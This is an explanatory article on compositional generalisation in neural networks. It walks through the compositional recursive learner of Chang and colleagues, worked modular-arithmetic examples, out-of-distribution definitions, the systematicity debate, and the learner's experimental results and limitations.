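# Compositional generalisation by composing learned transformations, and what it shows about behaviour outside the training distribution

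## Transformations, composition and inputs outside the training distribution

Compositional generalisation means handling known parts correctly in combinations that were absent from training. For example, a person who can double a number and can add 3 to one can do both in a row without being taught the combination. Whether an artificial neural network can do the same with operations it has learned from data is an old question in machine learning. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are changed during training to make its outputs match given examples. The question matters in practice because the possible combinations of even a few operations soon outnumber the examples in any training set. One line of work on it starts from the compositional recursive learner, a network with separate reusable parts. *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations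 as a Means for Generalization* (Chang, Levine and colleagues, 2018) introduced this network together with a general vocabulary for the problem.

### Representations, transformations and modules

A representation is the form in which a system holds a problem or an intermediate result, such as a string of tokens, an image, or a vector of activations (the numbers that a network's units produce for one input). A transformation is a function that turns one representation into another. Chang and colleagues define a problem as a pair of representations, one for the input and one for the output, so solving a problem means transforming the first into the second. Translating a sentence and labelling a photograph both fit this definition.

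A module is a reusable transformation or, in a network with built-in divisions, the separate part that computes it. Composition means applying each transformation to the output of the one before. For example, to evaluate 3 + 4 × 7 modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit), we first replace 4 × 7 with 8 and then 3 + 8 with 1. The end-to-end function is the mapping from the first input to the final output, whatever steps are used to compute it.

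Three operations on the digits 0 to 9, all modulo 10, can illustrate most of what follows. "Add 3" turns 4 into 7 and 8 into 1. "Double" turns 4 into 8 and 7 into 4. "Negate" subtracts the digit from 10, so 4 becomes 6, and 0 stays 0. Order matters, because starting from 4, "add 3, then double" gives 4, while "double, then add 3" gives 1. There are six ordered pairs of different operations. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on four of these pairs, using all ten digits as inputs, and holds out the other two for testing.

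| Sequence | End-to-end function of digit x | Starting from 4 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 3, then double | 2x + 6 | 4 → 7 → 4 | training |
| double, then add 3 | 2x + 3 | 4 → 8 → 1 | training |
| double, then negate | −2x | 4 → 8 → 2 | training |
| negate, then double | −2x | 4 → 6 → 2 | training |
| add 3, then negate | −x + 7 | 4 → 7 → 3 | held out |
| negate, then add 3 | −x + 3 | 4 → 6 → 9 | held out |

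The two held-out pairs in the table were chosen because they compute functions that no training pair computes. Doubling and negating, by contrast, give the same result in either order, a case that *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) calls composition equivalence. If the experimenter had held out "negate, then double", a network could have answered correctly by reusing the function it had learned for "double, then negate". Each operation also appears in training as both a first and a second step, so only the pairing of "add 3" with "negate" is new.

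With n modules, there are n^k possible sequences of length k, counting those that repeat a module. Three operations give 9 sequences of length two and 243 of length five. Ten modules give 100,000 sequences of length five. A table with one entry for each of those 100,000 sequences and each starting digit would have a million entries. Ten tables, one per module, would have a hundred entries in total, but would also require a procedure for applying them in turn.

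### The training distribution and what lies outside it

The training distribution is the probability distribution that training examples come from. In the digit example, an input is a sequence of operations and a starting digit. If every combination of the four training pairs and ten digits is equally likely, each of those 40 inputs has a probability of 1/40, and the 20 inputs with held-out pairs have a probability of zero.

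Test data are out of distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies this definition to the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. It distinguishes covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not. The digit test is an extreme covariate shift because arithmetic stays the same but the training and test inputs do not overlap. Pruthi and colleagues define their compositional tests so that training and test also share no module sequences, while the data the modules act on keep the same distribution. They therefore treat compositional generalisation as a form of out-of-distribution generalisation.

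*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label "out of distribution" indicates a mismatch between training and evaluation without identifying what changed. A photograph taken in fog and an unfamiliar pair of arithmetic operations can both be out of distribution for largely unrelated reasons, and success on one kind of change is poor evidence about the other.

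### Why a perfect fit to the training data settles little

Two different systems could fit the forty training examples. One is a lookup table with forty entries. The other is a composer, which stores the three operations separately and applies them in the order given. Both score 40 out of 40 in training, so the training score can't distinguish them. On the held-out pairs, the composer scores 20 out of 20. The table has no entry for any of these pairs, and if it returns a random digit instead, it will get about 2 of the 20 right.

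An ordinary test on examples from the training distribution also may not distinguish a system that composes from one that doesn't. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives an example from addition modulo 5. A table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 has no answer for 2 + 4, while the rule gives 1. The missing sums come from the same distribution as the stored ones, and testing on them is enough to show that the table fails. If the digit 9 is withheld from every training pair in the digit example and used for testing, the lookup table fails again. But a system that has learned 2x + 6, 2x + 3 and −2x as single functions, without separate steps for adding and doubling, answers every question correctly. It still has nothing to apply to "add 3, then negate", and only a test on held-out combinations reveals this.

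A model that genuinely composes its learned operations can still get new combinations wrong. Doubling modulo 10 gives the same result for digits five apart, so 2 and 7 both become 4. Suppose a composer's "add 3" works on even digits but adds 8 to odd ones. In "add 3, then double", the doubling hides the error, and in "double, then add 3", the faulty operation receives only even digits. The composer therefore fits all forty training examples, but on the held-out pairs it gets every even starting digit right and every odd one wrong, scoring 10 out of 20. Examples that included the intermediate digit would have revealed the fault.

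This situation is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how, in ordinary machine-learning practice, a training procedure can return any of several predictors that do equally well on the training distribution but may behave differently on other distributions. The predictor a network learns depends on the network's design, the training method and the particular examples. Much of the research on compositional generalisation examines how these factors affect which predictor is learned.

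### Four kinds of novelty

A test can go beyond training in several ways, and experimenters do not always keep them apart.

The mildest departure from the training distribution is a new combination of known parts, at a familiar length and with every part in a familiar position. The held-out digit pairs are one example. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives another from language, in which a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" must carry out the new command "jump twice and turn left". Every word in that command and every rule for joining them occurred in training.

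A part can also appear in a new position or order. Suppose the training set had kept "add 3, then double", "negate, then add 3" and both orders of doubling and negating, and that the test used "double, then add 3" and "add 3, then negate". A system that ignores order would fit every training example, because doubling and negating, the only pair trained in both orders, gives the same answer either way. It would get all twenty test answers wrong. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, tested this kind of novelty in transformers, the network design behind current language models. They gave each of five positions in a sequence its own four functions, and allowed any position to hold an identity function, which changes nothing. This allows 5^5, or 3,125, sequences. If any of the 21 functions can go in any position, there are 21^5,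 about 4 million. A network that has learned to apply each function only in its usual position can get the smaller set right and still fail on the rest.

A composition can also be new because it is longer than any in training. "Add 3, then double, then negate" takes 4 to 7, to 4, to 6. Both of its neighbouring pairs occur in the training set of the table above, but the third step is new. A composer that can apply only two operations would fail here even if every module were perfect, so the example tests both the modules and the procedure that applies them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separately test systematicity (recombining known parts) and productivity (handling sequences longer than those in training).

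The remaining kind of novelty is a new primitive, an operation that never occurred in training. If the digit network is asked to "square" 4, the correct answer is 6, but nothing it has learned connects that word with that function. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the same point about modules in general: a network has no opportunity to learn a module that is absent from every training task, and will generally fail wherever that module is needed. Such a failure is not evidence about composition. Only the other three kinds of novelty are compositional, because they use only known parts.

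Papers use these terms differently. Chang and colleagues count both new and longer combinations as tests of compositional generalisation, whereas *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses the term only for new combinations at familiar sizes and treats length generalisation separately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) calls known letters in a new order "compositional" and uses "out of distribution" only for strings that contain a new letter. Under the formal definition, both kinds of string are out of distribution. Two results that seem to conflict may therefore come from different tests.

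An experiment in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) shows how much the distinctions matter. Gangloff and Hůla trained a small network, with about a million weights, on Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid. Every puzzle obeyed the usual rule for rows and columns, plus two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. The network received a symbolic description of the extra rules, had to infer them from two solved puzzles, or got no information about them. The rules in a puzzle apply together, not in sequence, so the parallel with the digit example is partial. The figures are the percentage of puzzles the network completed with every cell correct.

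| What was new in the test | No rule information | Symbolic description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The set of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Pairs of rules never together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, with some pairs of its components never together in training | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| A rule, with every pair of its components together somewhere in training | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

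A new set of rules barely lowered the network's accuracy as long as training mixed the rules freely. When training kept two groups of rules apart and the test combined them, accuracy with the symbolic description fell to within five points of that with no information. The lower three rows of the table come from networks with different training sets, so comparisons between rows are not exact. The new rules in the last two rows are also less unfamiliar to the network than "square" is to the digit network. Each requires one column to equal another shifted by a fixed amount, and shares its components with other rules in the pool. Training included other links between columns for the last row, but none for the row above it. The network could do well on a new rule because a rule that is a new primitive at one level of description can be a new combination of familiar parts at a finer level. In the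 less favourable of these two cases, the network did worse with the correct description than with none. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that is always given the rules never learns to infer them from the grid. When they blanked the description in half of the training examples, accuracy rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent, above that of the network with no information.

### The systematicity challenge

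In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the human ability to recombine known parts to challenge neural networks, then called connectionist models. They observed that human language is systematic, in that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, because each phrase can be learned separately. They called a mind with such gaps "punctate" and thought any theory of mind that allowed for one was profoundly wrong. A symbolic system has no such gaps by default, because it builds the representation of a sentence from representations of its parts, and if it can represent one of these sentences, it already has the parts and rules to represent the other. The neural networks of the time came with no such guarantee. Training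 fitted their weights to the statistics of the examples, and nothing required the activations for "John loves the girl" to contain reusable parts for John, loving and the girl. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could at most be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. They attributed the weakness to the architecture, which meant that even after learning every sentence in its training set, a network might not be able to handle a rearrangement.

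Researchers disagree about whether networks have since met the challenge, partly because they disagree about what it was. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge networks by their behaviour. They argue that large language models combine concepts that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, and that people also follow rules imperfectly, so the remaining gap in compositionality is "smaller than ever before". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that the original question was about explanation. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could manage perfectly well with a list of the four, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. They also dispute the behavioural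 evidence. In their tests, a network that Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to infer small artificial languages from examples struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range.

The digit example shows why the two questions are hard to separate. A table with sixty entries would give the same correct answers as the composer on all six pairs. If a fourth operation is then taught on its own, the composer can immediately use it in six new pairs, while the table needs sixty more entries.

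## The compositional recursive learner: modules chosen by a controller

The compositional recursive learner of Chang and colleagues starts with random weights and has to learn both the operations and the order in which to apply them, whereas the composer in the digit example had three separate operations from the start. The learner's training examples show only a problem and its answer. Its main task is arithmetic modulo 10 in five languages: numerals, English, Spanish, Pig Latin and reversed English. For example, if the input is "three plus four times seven" and the target language is Spanish, the correct output is "uno".

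### The compositional problem graph

Chang and colleagues describe a family of related problems as a directed graph. Each node is a distribution of representations, such as all five-term expressions in English with their probabilities. A problem is a pair of nodes, and a solution is a path from the input node to the output node. Each step on the path has to work across the whole distribution it starts from.

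A composite problem is solved by solving other problems in sequence. The notation p_a = p_b ∘ p_c means that we solve p_a by first solving p_c and then giving its output to p_b, so p_c must end at the node where p_b begins. If p_c is translating French into English and p_b is translating English into Spanish, p_a is translating French into Spanish. A learner that has trained on p_b and p_c but never on p_a can still solve p_a by following two familiar edges of the graph, provided that the English it produces in the first step resembles the English it trained on in the second.

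Translation changes the type of the representation. Chang and colleagues call a problem recursive when the type stays the same, as when a five-term English expression becomes a four-term one. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is also recursive, since every move turns one arrangement of disks into another. Multilingual arithmetic combines both kinds of problem, because the learner has to shorten the expression and translate it.

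The learner receives an input, the name of the target language and, during training, the correct answer, but not the graph. Its path may therefore run through nodes the experimenter never planned, such as an expression partly in English and partly in numerals.

### One run of the learner

The controller reads the current representation and the target language and picks a module. The evaluator applies that module, which produces a new representation, and the controller reads again. The loop ends when the controller picks the HALT action, and the current representation becomes the output.

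For arithmetic there are two kinds of module. A reducer turns three neighbouring tokens into one. A translator applies the same function to every token and leaves the length of the expression unchanged. A trained learner could solve the example like this:

| Step | Current representation | Controller's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three plus four times seven | a reducer, applied to "four times seven" | three plus 8 |
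| 2 | three plus 8 | a reducer, applied to all three tokens | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | a translator into Spanish | uno |
| 4 | uno | HALT | uno |

The controller has to choose a position as well as a reducer. Step 1 has three possible windows. Adding "three plus four" first would lead to 7 × 7 and the wrong answer, 9, while "plus four times" is not a calculation. The design doesn't rule out either choice, so the controller has to learn the order of operations from its rewards.

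The table simplifies the intermediate results. For each token, a module outputs a probability distribution over the 66 entries of the vocabulary: ten digits and three operators in each of five languages, plus a stop token. The "8" in the table is the most probable entry, but the next module receives the full distribution.

The controller is a recurrent network that reads the expression one token at a time. It first chooses whether to halt, reduce or translate, and then which module to use and where. The modules are much simpler. Each reducer is a small two-layer network, and each translator is a single weight matrix. If the controller picks HALT while more than one token remains, nothing happens and the run continues. Chang and colleagues compare this to the way a simulated agent that walks into a maze wall usually stays where it is.

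Now suppose the same expression arrives in Pig Latin and the answer must be in Spanish, a pair that never occurred in training. Problems with Pig Latin inputs and numeral outputs have already taught the learner to reduce the expression to a numeral, and problems with numeral inputs and Spanish outputs have taught it to translate that numeral. The modules can therefore do what they did in training, and only the controller has the new task of choosing familiar modules for an unfamiliar pair of languages. Chang and colleagues think this division of labour explains why the learner can generalise.

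### Choosing modules as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Chang and colleagues use a meta-level version, whose actions are computations inside the learner. The states are the successive representations, and the actions are the modules and HALT. The evaluator supplies the transitions, because applying a module to one representation determines the next. At the end, the controller receives a reward of 1 if the most probable output token is correct and 0 if it is not. Every computation step costs 0.01. The formal definition also has a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, a run that applies T modules before halting earns

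1 − 0.01T if the answer is correct, and −0.01T if it is wrong.

The run in the table applies three modules and earns 0.97. Halting at "1" would avoid a 0.01 step penalty but forfeit the reward, because the answer has to be in Spanish. An extra step increases the expected return whenever it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. Chang and colleagues chose 0.01 after also trying 0.001, 0.1 and 1. A ten-term expression needs nine reductions, so with a penalty of 0.1 per step even a perfect solution would earn only 0.1. With a penalty of 1, no run that used a module could earn more than zero.

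This decision process comes from metareasoning, the study of how a system should allocate its own computation. In *Learning to select computations* (Lieder, Callaway and colleagues, 2017), computations don't affect the outside world, so each one has a negative immediate reward and is worthwhile only if it improves a later decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the average number of computations under an optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. The arithmetic learner has a similar limit. Its reward is at most 1 and each step has a penalty of 0.01, so a run of more than 100 steps loses reward overall even when its answer is correct.

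*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) has the same structure of computations, penalties for computing and a stop action, but its state records all computations so far and their outcomes. The compositional recursive learner's controller works from the current representation, so if a reducer turns "four times seven" into the wrong digit, later steps can't recover the original numbers. Another difference is that the learner's modules change during training. *Search as Computation Allocation* treats algorithms with different computations or transitions as different decision processes, so by that standard the controller has a new decision process after every update to the modules.

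### How the modules and the controller learn

Chang and colleagues train the modules by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. This works through a chain of modules because each module's output varies smoothly with its weights and input. The error is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability in the final output. If the correct answer is "uno", the error is about 0.69 when its probability is 0.5 and about 0.11 when its probability is 0.9. A reducer that appears four times in a chain gets a correction from each use.

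Backpropagation can't train the controller in the same way, because the choice between modules is discrete. The controller instead learns by proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded choices more likely while limiting how far one update can change the controller's behaviour. Another network estimates how much reward to expect from the current expression, as a baseline for judging the result. The controller updates after every 1,024 runs and the modules after every 256.

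The two learning processes depend on each other, which Chang and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. Rewards favour the right order of operations only when the modules calculate reasonably well, but the controller must apply the modules in a reasonable order for them to receive useful corrections. If the learner answers "nueve" in the example above, the answer alone does not show whether the controller added before multiplying or a reducer miscalculated.

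They believe that random differences in the initial weights start the process. Suppose one of two untrained reducers happens to be slightly better at multiplication. Runs that use it for multiplication earn slightly more reward, so the controller's next update makes that choice more likely. The reducer then receives more multiplication examples and improves at them, which makes the controller even more likely to choose it for multiplication. The other reducer can specialise in addition in the same way.

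In a second task, the learner corrects images of handwritten digits that the experimenters have rotated, scaled or shifted. *Neural Software Abstractions* (Chang, 2023) explains that every module starts by leaving the image unchanged, and that randomness in the controller's choices makes the modules diverge.

The same feedback could also concentrate all the work in one module if that module were slightly better at everything early on. *Domain Adaptation* (2019), a set of reading notes on machine-learning papers, raises this possibility for the image task. Every module in that task turns one image into another, and a single reward at the end gives the controller little basis for telling the modules apart.

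### Pressures toward reusable modules

Even if the modules specialise, they may not learn anything reusable. The training set contains 20 of the 25 possible pairings of an input language with an output language, with 2,310 examples of each. If each pairing had its own module, each module would learn from only 2,310 examples, and the five held-out pairings would have no trained module. A single module that handled every pairing could learn from all 46,200 examples, but nothing would separate the steps that problems share from the details of each pairing. It could fit the 20 training pairings without learning any step that it could reuse in the other five.

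A better division lies between these extremes. Chang and colleagues count one reducer and five translators as enough for all 25 pairings. The reducer can reduce any expression to one digit in a fixed language, and a translator can then put that digit into the target language. Three features of the training are meant to favour this kind of division.

The first is a diverse set of problems. Each input language appears with four output languages, and each output language with four input languages. A module that reduces Pig Latin expressions to numerals is useful for several of these pairings, so it receives more training than a module that serves only one. Diversity also makes it harder to fit a separate solution for each pairing when there are few modules.

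Each module also has only a local view of the problem. A reducer receives three tokens at a time, and a translator treats each token separately, so neither can solve a long expression alone. Only the controller receives the target language. If a reducer also received it, the reducer could learn one behaviour for Pig Latin with an English target and another for Pig Latin with a numeral target, and neither would necessarily help with Spanish. In his later dissertation, Chang calls this kind of restriction "partial modification". The designer splits a module's potential input into two parts and lets the module use only one. Changes in the other part then can't affect what the module does, which makes the module easier to reuse in new settings.

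Modules can still become specific to a target language that is hidden from them. If the controller uses one reducer only for problems with Spanish targets, that reducer will learn to produce Spanish even though its input does not include the target language. Whether this happens depends partly on how many modules of each kind the experimenter provides.

The remaining pressure is a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy problems to harder ones. Training starts with two-term expressions and adds longer ones every 100,000 iterations, up to five terms. A two-term expression has three tokens, so there is only one place to apply a reducer. A five-term expression has nine tokens and needs four reductions, with seven possible windows for the first, then five, three and one. That makes 105 sequences of windows and, with three reducers to choose from at each step, 8,505 possible sequences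 of reductions, compared with three for the two-term expression. An untrained controller is therefore far more likely to find a useful sequence by chance on short problems. Once it can solve those, a three-term expression is only one reduction away from a familiar case. The curriculum was necessary in the multilingual task, where a learner trained only on five-term expressions did not generalise.

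Chang and colleagues describe the modules' specialisation as spontaneous, and no one tells a reducer to multiply or to produce numerals. But the experimenters decide that some modules will combine three tokens and others will translate token by token, so much of the division between calculation and translation is present before training begins.

### Factoring representations and factoring computations

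A learner can have reusable parts in its representation or in its computation. One way to factor the representation is to describe a scene as a set of objects and the relations between them. A network can then apply the same function to every object and handle a scene with more objects than the training scenes had. The compositional recursive learner instead factors the computation. It keeps the current problem in one representation and changes that representation using a procedure divided into modules.

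Chang's dissertation includes an example of the first approach, in which a system rearranges blocks on a table. The system learns to represent each block separately and to distinguish the features that an action changes, such as location, from those that stay the same, such as colour. It can then apply what it learns about moving one block to other blocks. After training on scenes with four blocks, it satisfied 94 per cent of the initially unmet goals in new four-block problems and 89 per cent in seven-block problems.

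Chang and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and the arithmetic task benefits from both. Its input is already a sequence of separate digits and operators, so a reducer can work on "four times seven" and leave the rest of the expression alone. Images are not already divided in this way, and Chang and colleagues list the choice of representation for less symbolic tasks as an open problem.

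### Limits of the method

The learner can build only linear chains, in which each module works on the output of the one before. It can still evaluate 3 × 4 + 5 × 7, because the second product stays in the expression while a reducer works on the first. A program with branches could compute the two products separately and then join the results, which would help when one representation can't conveniently hold all the unfinished work. The experimenter also has to choose the number of modules in advance.

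A larger limit is that the learner depends on a curriculum and on constraints specific to each domain. In arithmetic, the experimenters supply reducers and translators and order the problems by length. In the image task, they restrict one module to producing a rotation angle, another a scaling factor and the others shifts. Chang and colleagues describe finding the right subproblems without either kind of help as a major challenge.

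A robot-control system in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control* (2020) later learned without a hand-made curriculum. It picks programs to practise at random, and its controller uses a learned model of what each basic program does to search through possible combinations before acting. The compositional recursive learner's controller has no such model and has to learn from the results of complete runs, so the robot system's success does not show that the older method could also learn without a curriculum.

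Joint training is the other main difficulty. Chang and colleagues found it hard to tune, and the trained learner's accuracy on longer problems varied between runs. Later work by Chang and others identified a possible weakness in how the controller learns. They call a learning method modular if feedback can change one decision without also changing unrelated ones. They proved that policy-gradient methods, including proximal policy optimisation, are not modular. Some methods that learn each action's value from the next step alone are modular, but Chang notes in *Ph.D. Research* that this holds only for decision sequences without cycles.

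The dissertation tests an alternative in which each action has its own bidder. At every step, the highest bidder applies its action and sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. The bidders learn from their own gains and losses. In a small task where the best sequence changed from A, B, C to A, B, D, this system adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than proximal policy optimisation. In a version of the digit-image task, it learned to choose transformations that allowed a classifier to identify the digit, with an average reward of 0.933 out of 1. But the experimenters had specified those transformations in advance, so the bidders did not have to learn while the modules were still changing.

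## What the compositional recursive learner could and could not do

Chang and colleagues presented their work on the compositional recursive learner at a workshop in 2018 and in final form at the ICLR conference in 2019. They tested the learner on arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in five languages, and handwritten digits that they had rotated, scaled or shifted. In each task they compared it with monolithic networks, which have no built-in modules and map the input directly to the answer.

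### Arithmetic in numerals

The simplest task uses only numerals, so the learner needs reducers but no translators. It trained on expressions of 2 to 10 terms with the operators +, − and ×, all modulo 10. The training set had 210 two-term expressions and 700 of each greater length, for a total of 5,810. The main text gives 6,510, but the counts in the data table add up to 5,810. About 2 × 10^14 expressions of these lengths exist, so the learner saw fewer than three in every hundred billion. The tests used new expressions of 10 and 20 terms.

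The monolithic network was recurrent, like the learner's controller, and had to carry forward whatever it needed in its activations. When it trained on the same expressions as the learner, it fitted them but failed both tests. The learner did much better on both, with around 80 per cent accuracy on 20-term expressions. The monolithic network also succeeded on both tests once it had ten times as much data, so in this task the built-in modules reduced the amount of data needed but were not necessary to handle the longer expressions.

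Chang and colleagues also tested two easier versions of the learner. In one, they fixed the controller by hand and trained only the modules. In the other, they supplied finished modules and trained only the controller, which had to learn the order in which to apply them and could choose only three-token windows with an operator in the middle. Both versions passed the tests, as did the full learner, which learned the modules and the controller together. The full learner's controller could choose any window, but it learned to choose ones like "2 + 3" more often than ones like "× 4 −". Because all three versions have separate modules, comparing them tests joint training but can't show how much the modules themselves contribute.

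An earlier program-learning system by Jonathon Cai, Richard Shin and Dawn Song handled longer problems more accurately than the compositional recursive learner. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that their learner was trained only on final answers, without the correct intermediate steps.

### Two runs on twenty terms

Chang and colleagues show two randomly selected runs on 20-term expressions, one successful and one not. In the successful run, the controller sometimes added before multiplying, but only where the order did not affect the answer. For example, it added 9 + 9 at the end of the expression while 6 × 1 × 3 was still unsolved at the beginning.

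In the unsuccessful run, the learner made two mistakes and answered 4 instead of 0. In its fourth reduction, a reducer turned 3 × 4 into 4 instead of 2. This was harmless because the result belonged to the product 5 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 8 × 0 × 1, which is 0 whatever the other factors are. The seventh reduction caused the failure. The expression still contained 6 − 3 × 5 × 3, which is 6 − 45, or 1 modulo 10. The controller applied a reducer to 6 − 3 first, leaving 3 × 5 × 3, which is 5 modulo 10. That made the whole expression too large by 4, and no later step changed its value.

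The reducer calculated 6 − 3 correctly, so testing each module separately would not have revealed this second mistake. Checking only final answers would have missed the first mistake, because a run with only that mistake would still have earned the full reward for a correct answer.

The controller also chose HALT too early in both runs. In the unsuccessful run, it did so several times in a row with eight terms left. The run continued because the experimenters had set HALT to have no effect until one token remains. The learner's ability to finish long expressions therefore depends partly on a rule it did not learn.

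### Arithmetic in five languages

The multilingual task tests new combinations and greater length together. Of the 46,200 training examples, 4,200 had two terms, and 14,000 each had three, four and five terms. For the 20 training pairings, these included 70 per cent of all possible two-term examples, but only about one in 11,600 of the possible five-term examples. The tests used the five held-out pairings, with examples of five and ten terms.

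The recurrent network received the target language with every token. Chang and colleagues also gave it extra help because they suspected that the windows and the two kinds of module might give their learner an advantage specific to arithmetic. They first trained the recurrent network to translate numerals into every other language and to solve three-term problems in numerals, until it did both perfectly. They then mixed these exercises into the main training so that it would not forget them. The network needed four times as many hidden units to learn everything.

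| Network | Training examples | New pairings, 5 terms | New pairings, 10 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional recursive learner | 46,200 | generalises | generalises |
| The same, without a curriculum | 14,000, all of five terms | fails | fails |
| Recurrent network | 46,200 | fails | fails |
| Recurrent network | about ten times as many | generalises | fails |
| Recurrent network with extra exercises | about ten times as many | generalises | fails |

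With more data, the recurrent network could handle new pairings at a familiar length, as it had handled new expressions in numerals. Neither more data nor the extra exercises enabled it to handle new pairings at twice that length.

The learner's accuracy was about 60 per cent even on 100-term expressions, which are twenty times as long as any in training. A random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time. A 100-term expression needs 99 reductions, so the final answer can often be wrong even when the error rate per step is low.

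Across the six runs of each experiment, the learner's results usually varied much more than the recurrent network's, as the reading notes in *Domain Adaptation* point out. The notes also describe the paper as missing crucial implementation details, though Chang and colleagues released their code.

The learner also succeeded only late in training. All the training data was in use after 300,000 iterations, but accuracy was then only about 20 per cent on the training problems and 15 per cent on the tests. The modules and the controller's choices did not settle into a useful form until around 1.5 million iterations. Chang and colleagues conclude that the early curriculum was crucial to generalisation more than a million iterations later. However, the table shows that the learner without a curriculum also had less than a third as many examples and no short ones, so the experiment can't separate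 the effect of introducing short problems first from the effect of having them at all. A curriculum was not enough by itself, since the recurrent network had one too.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a network with modules needs to reuse them within a run. They built a version of their learner that works like a routing network, an earlier design that sends each input through a fixed number of steps. Each step has its own set of modules, and each step and target language has its own controller. A reducer that learns to multiply in the first step therefore can't be used in the second, and the number of weights grows with the number of steps. The original learner did significantly better. This is stronger evidence for reuse than the comparison with the recurrent network, because both systems have modules and a mechanism for choosing them. But the routing version also can't take extra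 steps, so reuse isn't the only difference.

The recurrent network also has to keep the whole expression in a fixed number of activations, while the learner can replace "four times seven" with its result and continue with a shorter expression. The extra exercises taught the recurrent network the individual steps but gave it nowhere to write down intermediate results. Its design also dates from 2014, and the experiments did not include a transformer. They therefore show that this modular system outperformed one kind of monolithic network, but they don't establish which of the system's features produced the advantage.

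### From Pig Latin to Spanish

The learner's intermediate results are readable, so readers can check how it handles a new pairing of languages. Chang and colleagues show a ten-term example with a Pig Latin input and a Spanish target, a pairing absent from training. The input is 0 − 6 + 1 + 7 × 3 × 6 − 3 + 7 − 7 × 7, with "usplay", "inusmay" and "imestay" for plus, minus and times. The expression equals 76, and its last digit is 6, so the correct answer is "seis".

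| Step | Tokens the module receives | Calculation modulo 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | evensay imestay evensay | 7 × 7 = 9 | nine |
| 2 | eethray imestay ixsay | 3 × 6 = 8 | 8 |
| 3 | evensay imestay 8 | 7 × 8 = 6 | 6 |
| 4 | oneyay usplay 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | seven |
| 5 | erozay inusmay ixsay | 0 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| 6 | seven inusmay eethray | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 usplay 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 usplay evensay | 8 + 7 = 5 | 5 |
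| 9 | 5 inusmay nine | 5 − 9 = 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | translation only | seis |

The controller does all the multiplications first. It then adds and subtracts in its own order, but never separates a number from the minus sign in front of it. In step 4, for instance, adding the "6 + 1" near the start of the expression would have changed the result, because that 6 was being subtracted.

Two reducers do the first nine steps, one always producing numerals and the other always producing English words, whatever language they receive. By step 9, the expression contains a numeral, a Pig Latin operator and an English word. Chang and colleagues had expected each module to specialise in one input and one output language, and were surprised that the modules tended to specialise only by output. This helps with new language pairings, because a reducer that turns any language into numerals works just as well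 when the final answer has to be in Spanish.

The last step matters most for compositional generalisation because it joins two pairings that the learner had encountered only separately. Chang and colleagues found the same extra translation step in many other runs.

They also counted the controller's steps, which averaged 3.9 in training, 6.6 in testing and 15.4 on the longer test expressions. They interpret the increase as the controller taking additional steps to solve unfamiliar problems. Much of the increase is due to length, because an expression with five terms needs four reductions and one with ten needs nine. The training average is below four, so the training set must include shorter expressions. Some of the remaining steps are translations, and some may be premature attempts to halt.

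### Four reducers and no translators

How well the learner generalises depends on which modules the experimenters provide. In one variation, they gave it four reducers and no translators, and it fitted the training problems but failed on longer expressions with new language pairings.

The reason is easiest to see with a two-term expression, such as "three plus four" in Pig Latin. Only one reduction is possible, and there is no translator to change the result afterwards. Each of the four reducers has one most probable output for these three tokens, so together they can give the answer in at most four languages. Each input language appears in training with four output languages, so a learner that fits the training set must use all four reducers for those languages and has none left for the fifth. Longer expressions allow more routes, since a reducer can put an intermediate result into another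 language, but nothing in training requires the learner to find them.

Chang and colleagues then added five translators to the four reducers. The learner could still have fitted the training set by ignoring the translators, and would then have failed in the same way. Instead, it consistently avoided complete failure, and some runs reached 100 per cent on the test. Training was also slightly faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that learning to translate an expression into a familiar form may be easier than learning to handle every input language separately in each reducer. If so, the translators helped by making the reusable solution easier to learn.

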